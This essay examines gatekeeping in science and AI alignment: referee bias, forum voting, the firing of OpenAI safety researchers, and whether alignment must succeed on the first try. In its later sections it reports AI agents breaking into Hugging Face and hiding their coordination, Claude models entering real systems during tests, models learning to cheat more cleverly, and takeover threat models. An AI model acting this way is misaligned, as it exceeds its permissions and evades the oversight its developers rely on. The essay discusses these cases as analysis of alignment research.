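Researchers sometimes end an argument by declaring that their opponents don't belong in the field. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this boundary-work in a 1983 article, which showed that scientists describe science differently depending on whom they want to exclude. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for instance, called science practical and tied to observation when he contrasted it with religion, but theoretical and valuable for its own sake when he contrasted it with the work of engineers and mechanics. Both descriptions are partly true, but Tyndall chose between them according to whether he was competing with the clergy or with engineers for authority and money. Gieryn found that scientists use boundary-work when they want to expand into a rival's territory, expel a competitor, or protect themselves from outside control.

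The 2023 letter against integrated information theory was an attempt to expel the theory. Its 124 signers released it a few months after the first results of the test comparing the theory with global neuronal workspace theory. They objected to news coverage that treated the theory as leading and well tested. They argued that the experiments had tested only some secondary ideas, and that the theory has strange implications, such as that an inactive grid of simple electronic parts could be conscious. They concluded that the theory should be called pseudoscience until someone could test it as a whole. The philosopher David Chalmers, who also sees many problems in the theory, compared using that label to dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute.

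In 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* published a fuller version of the criticism and a reply. The critics argued that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, and his colleagues presented the dispute as a clash between two paradigms, one that starts from what experience is like and one that starts from what the brain does. In a third article, Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth wanted the field to get beyond such labels.

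Readers could learn much more from the 2025 exchange than from the letter, because in the exchange the critics had to say what can't be tested and why. Their complaint about secondary ideas is weaker than it sounds. Lakatos would have replied that nobody can test the hard core of any theory, including Newton's, without auxiliary assumptions. The complaint about the inactive grid is stronger, since it is hard to imagine a measurement that would show whether the grid is conscious. But it applies to only one claim, and an editor can raise it with an author without deciding whether the author is a scientist.

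Arguments over AI also contain plenty of boundary-work, including labels that don't identify a premise anyone could check. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* reports that other camps use "doomer" to mock people who worry about extinction, and that some people in AI ethics call that worry a distraction from present harms. According to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*, President Trump called the new safety worries a "hoax" in the autumn of 2026.

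### Do gatekeepers favour the accepted view?

In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney tested whether referees judge a paper more harshly when its results contradict their views. He sent 75 referees of a behaviourist journal a paper on whether rewarding people for an activity makes them lose interest in it. Behaviourists generally thought that it doesn't. Every copy had the same introduction and methods, but some reported results that supported the behaviourist view and others reported results that contradicted it. Referees who read supporting results rated the methods 4.2 out of 6 on average, while those who read contradicting results rated the same methods 2.4. The manuscript also contained a small inconsistency that Mahoney hadn't intended. About a quarter of the first group noticed it, compared with about 70% of the second.

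Only about 15 people read each version, and they all worked in one area of psychology, but a larger experiment in 2010 found something similar. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues sent two versions of an invented trial to more than 200 referees at orthopaedic journals. The referees found about twice as many planted errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments as in the version that reported a benefit. These referees favoured positive results rather than an accepted theory. In both experiments, though, the referees mostly did honest work but checked more carefully when they disliked the answer. A journal can counter this by asking referees to judge the methods before they see the results.

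Famous scientists can keep dissenters away even without refereeing their work. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. They compared each one's specialty with similar specialties whose leaders were still alive. After a leader died, former collaborators published much less in the specialty, while people who had never worked with the leader published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

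Very few of the dead scientists had been editing journals or sitting on grant committees when they died, so direct obstruction can't explain much of the effect. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. They also found that fewer outsiders entered after a leader's death where the leader's collaborators controlled funding or journals, which suggests that a close-knit group can continue to deter outsiders. An editor who has never rejected a dissenting paper therefore can't conclude that dissenters feel welcome, because some may never have written their papers. Alignment is a small field with several prominent founders, and some people in it probably hesitate to contradict them. The founders could do the most to change this, for example by naming the criticisms of their work that they would like someone to pursue.

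### Forum moderation and membership

Much of the debate in AI alignment takes place on websites, where moderators and voters do what referees do in other fields. Only members can post directly to the Alignment Forum. Everyone else can post on its larger sister site, LessWrong, and a member or moderator may then promote the post to the Forum. LessWrong's moderators check what newcomers write before others see it. In 2023, when public interest in AI brought in many new people, the moderators raised their standard for posts about AI. They also began making rejected posts public, usually with a short reason for the rejection.

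These rules meet Longino's norms fairly well. Rejected authors have a venue, and a published list of rejections lets outsiders check the moderators' judgement. LessWrong also has readers vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it, so they can mark a comment as well argued but wrong. Members of a field need to be able to make that judgement if they are expected to know an argument without having to accept it.

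The weighting of votes is harder to defend. Members whose posts have earned many votes get more powerful votes themselves. Suppose 80% of members hold the majority view and, because others liked their posts, their votes count three times as much as the minority's. Their share of the voting power is

(0.8 × 3) / (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.92

The weighting favors long-standing members because they are better at spotting a tired argument, and Longino allowed authority to vary with competence. But people also vote for comments they agree with, so votes measure popularity as well as competence, and a small advantage can grow. Moderators could use Mahoney's method to check whether agreement affects judgments of quality. They would give volunteers two versions of a post with the same reasoning but opposite conclusions, and compare the quality scores.

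### When the gatekeeper is an employer

An author rejected by one journal can try another, but a researcher dismissed by an AI company loses access to its models and data as well as a salary. In an early case from AI ethics, Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let staff from the evaluation group METR work in its offices for six days, with Korbak as their technical contact.

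Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints a 9 October statement by the company's research leaders. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that raising concerns had anything to do with the firings, and declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

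The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that someone at OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was actually fired for warning that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

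Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. All three had criticised the industry in public while OpenAI employed them. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he was allowed to say so. OpenAI tolerated these remarks, which is some evidence for its account. But the three lost their jobs soon after an outside investigation that embarrassed the company, and Korbak had been central to it, so the timing is some evidence for their side. A real breach of confidentiality and a wish to be rid of critics could both have played a part.

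The effect of the firings on other staff depends less on the true reason than on what they believe it was. Employees who can't find out what the three researchers did wrong can protect themselves only by talking less to outsiders. In their open letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody would have to guess. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls clear rules a key early test of the company's good faith. The test is fair because OpenAI could pass it without revealing anything about the three. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's main recommendations to go ahead with outside auditors, keep models monitorable and support open discussion, but Mowshowitz notes that it would have said so whether or not it agreed.

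### How to reopen a premise

A field that has stopped arguing about a premise needs a way to reopen it, or an early mistake could last for decades. Its members can do three things while they still believe the premise.

Researchers who rely on a settled premise can write down what would count against it. Anthropic did this for the risk that AI will speed up its own development, by setting an early warning threshold. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed that threshold. Setting a threshold can thus start an argument that might otherwise not have happened. But a test can become too easy to be informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's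 186-page report, notes that the models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests, which left the company less sure of its own rating. Whoever names a test should therefore also name a harder one to replace it, and someone other than the premise's defenders to judge the result.

Research fields can set dates for reviewing their shared premises. Otherwise, a premise is reviewed only when a critic is angry or famous enough to force the question. The interval should depend on how fast new evidence arrives. Two years might suit a claim in pure mathematics, while a claim about what AI models can do may need review every few months.

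Research fields can also pay someone to make the best case against a settled premise, and they should choose someone who believes that case. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), a group member who sincerely disagreed prompted more original thinking than one whom the experimenters had told to play devil's advocate. The critic also needs protection afterwards, such as a contract that runs past the date of the review, because a researcher who expects to seek a job with the premise's defenders soon will probably soften the criticism.

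### Must alignment succeed on the first try?

This premise is a good test of the method because some researchers gave it up in early 2026, and events later that year made others more worried. It combines three claims:

1. If a system powerful enough to take over tries to do so and succeeds, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.
2. A new model will gain that much power suddenly, before its developers can react.
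3. Weaker models will not reveal the faults that matter at that point.

The first claim is true almost by definition, and even Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on it. The other two are empirical, and they are why people thought practice would not help.

Many people who worked on AI in the 2010s believed all three, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. They had good reasons at the time. The leading systems, such as AlphaZero, learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, and nobody knew how to teach such systems human values. Progress could also be sudden. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, recall that Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best within a year. Bensinger and his colleagues at MIRI still expected human extinction if anyone built superintelligent AI with anything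 like current methods.

Then developers began to train models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models gained a working understanding of ideas such as "harmful". Abilities also grew in fairly small steps from one model to the next. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative work. He argued that alignment is easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and learn from each failure. He thought no single model would gain a decisive advantage, since new models need huge amounts of capital, improve slowly during training, and have so far improved very smoothly. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argued that developers can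 improve their safeguards along with their models.

Garriga-Alonso's reasons set a good example for giving up a premise, because anyone can check them later. But almost all of them concern the second claim, and the third was as open in January as it had been before. Leike himself said that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", since the models were not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, agreed that the hard part would come when systems are smarter than the people who oversee them.

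Evidence on the second claim has since become less reassuring. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a look back at the year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that by March Anthropic had "stumbled upon" the hacking ability of a nation state in its Mythos model. That would be a jump if the company's own forecasts had put such ability much later. Without a forecast recorded beforehand, Yudkowsky can call it a surprise and Garriga-Alonso can call it the next point on a smooth curve.

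Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR has also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even without a sudden jump, faster progress leaves developers fewer chances to practise. Suppose they have time for four rounds of testing and repair before models become dangerous, and each round has a 70% chance of catching a given fault. The chance of missing the fault every time is 0.3⁴, or a little under 1%. If progress doubles in speed and leaves time for only two rounds, that chance rises to 0.3², or 9%. These figures assume that a fault that survives one round is no harder to find in the next. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, gives a reason to doubt this, since models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

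In one way, the incidents that came to light between July and September 2026 count against the third claim. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well on a task, and researchers had seen weaker models cheat for years. OpenAI and others could study what went wrong and tighten their monitoring, much as Leike had predicted. But the agents had also worked together in large numbers and hidden what they were doing, which few people had tested for.

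Developers were also slow to notice problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed the fourth, from January, and found it only in August, seven months later. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious.

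People read these events very differently. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to seize full control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But the third claim doesn't depend on volition, because a fault that no test revealed is dangerous whether it comes from a goal or a habit.

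The resignations are weaker evidence for the first-try premise than the publicity suggests. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind in August and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September, both warning about AI systems that improve themselves. Engels said that nobody knows how to make AI safe enough for that. They gave up good jobs, so they were presumably sincere, but Garriga-Alonso also gave up a job, for the opposite reason. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned soon afterwards. According to Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he is not especially worried about extinction. He objected to how carelessly the companies work. At least two of the departures therefore don't support the premise.

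Shortly before METR's review in October, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They also found the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

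A good safety record is worth less if the people who keep it would miss many of the faults. Suppose someone gives the third claim a 50% chance. If it is true, they expect a year without a serious new kind of fault 20% of the time, and if it is false, 60% of the time. After such a year they should lower their estimate to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%

Now suppose that developers would overlook half of the years in which such a fault is present. A year will then look quiet 60% of the time if the claim is true (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) and 80% of the time if it is false (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). After a year that merely looks quiet, the estimate should fall only to

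0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 43%

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it redacted nothing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. This dependence is a reason to discount METR's reassurance more than its criticism, because an evaluator that wants to keep its access has little to gain from finding fault.

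The sorting tests for premises would now give each claim a different status. A field can reasonably require researchers to accept the first. Researchers should know the arguments for the other two, and editors should publish papers that assume either answer. Dropping the claim about a sudden jump was a sensible response to the evidence of early 2026, and given the present speed of progress, the question deserves another look. Nobody had good grounds to drop the claim about hidden faults. The natural time to review it next is when an outside evaluator first concludes that a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, because the developer will then have to rely on its safeguards and alignment training, and METR found little support for confidence in them.

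### Signs that the line is too tight or too loose

When a field treats too much as settled, the easiest sign to measure is private doubt. An editor can survey referees anonymously about a premise and compare their answers with their signed reviews. If 40% doubt it in private and 5% in public, fear or politeness is producing agreement that should come from evidence. AE Studio's survey suggests that people may even be afraid to disagree with a majority that doesn't exist.

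A training programme can check whether its recruitment favours a particular conclusion by comparing the beliefs of the people it admits with those of equally skilled applicants it turns down. If nine in ten of those admitted already expect a catastrophe and only half of those rejected do, the programme is selecting for that belief. A later survey will then find strong agreement among its graduates, but this won't show that the belief is correct. Organisers can select for a belief unintentionally by advertising where people already agree with them, as Refine did.

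The third sign is a premise that hundreds of papers depend on but that no study from the past three years could have refuted. This sign takes longer to find, because someone has to list the premises on which the most work depends and count the recent studies that could have refuted each one. Such a premise may be true, but researchers have no recent reason to think so.

When a field treats too few premises as settled, researchers keep having the same argument. A reader can check for this by taking twenty recent papers on a dispute and counting how many raise an objection without mentioning that an older paper answered it. Shwed and Bearman's citation networks showed that smoking researchers in the 1950s kept returning to old questions. Researchers also fail to build on one another's results. If hardly any paper starts from another group's finding, each group is probably still defending its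 own foundations because everything remains open to dispute.

A field can require too little agreement overall while the schools within it require too much. Alignment's schools seldom build on each other's results, which suggests that the field as a whole requires too little. Yet within a school, a student who doubts the founder's main assumption may find it hard to get a mentor's endorsement. A grant that doesn't depend on the mentor would help that student, but loosening the rules for the whole field would not.
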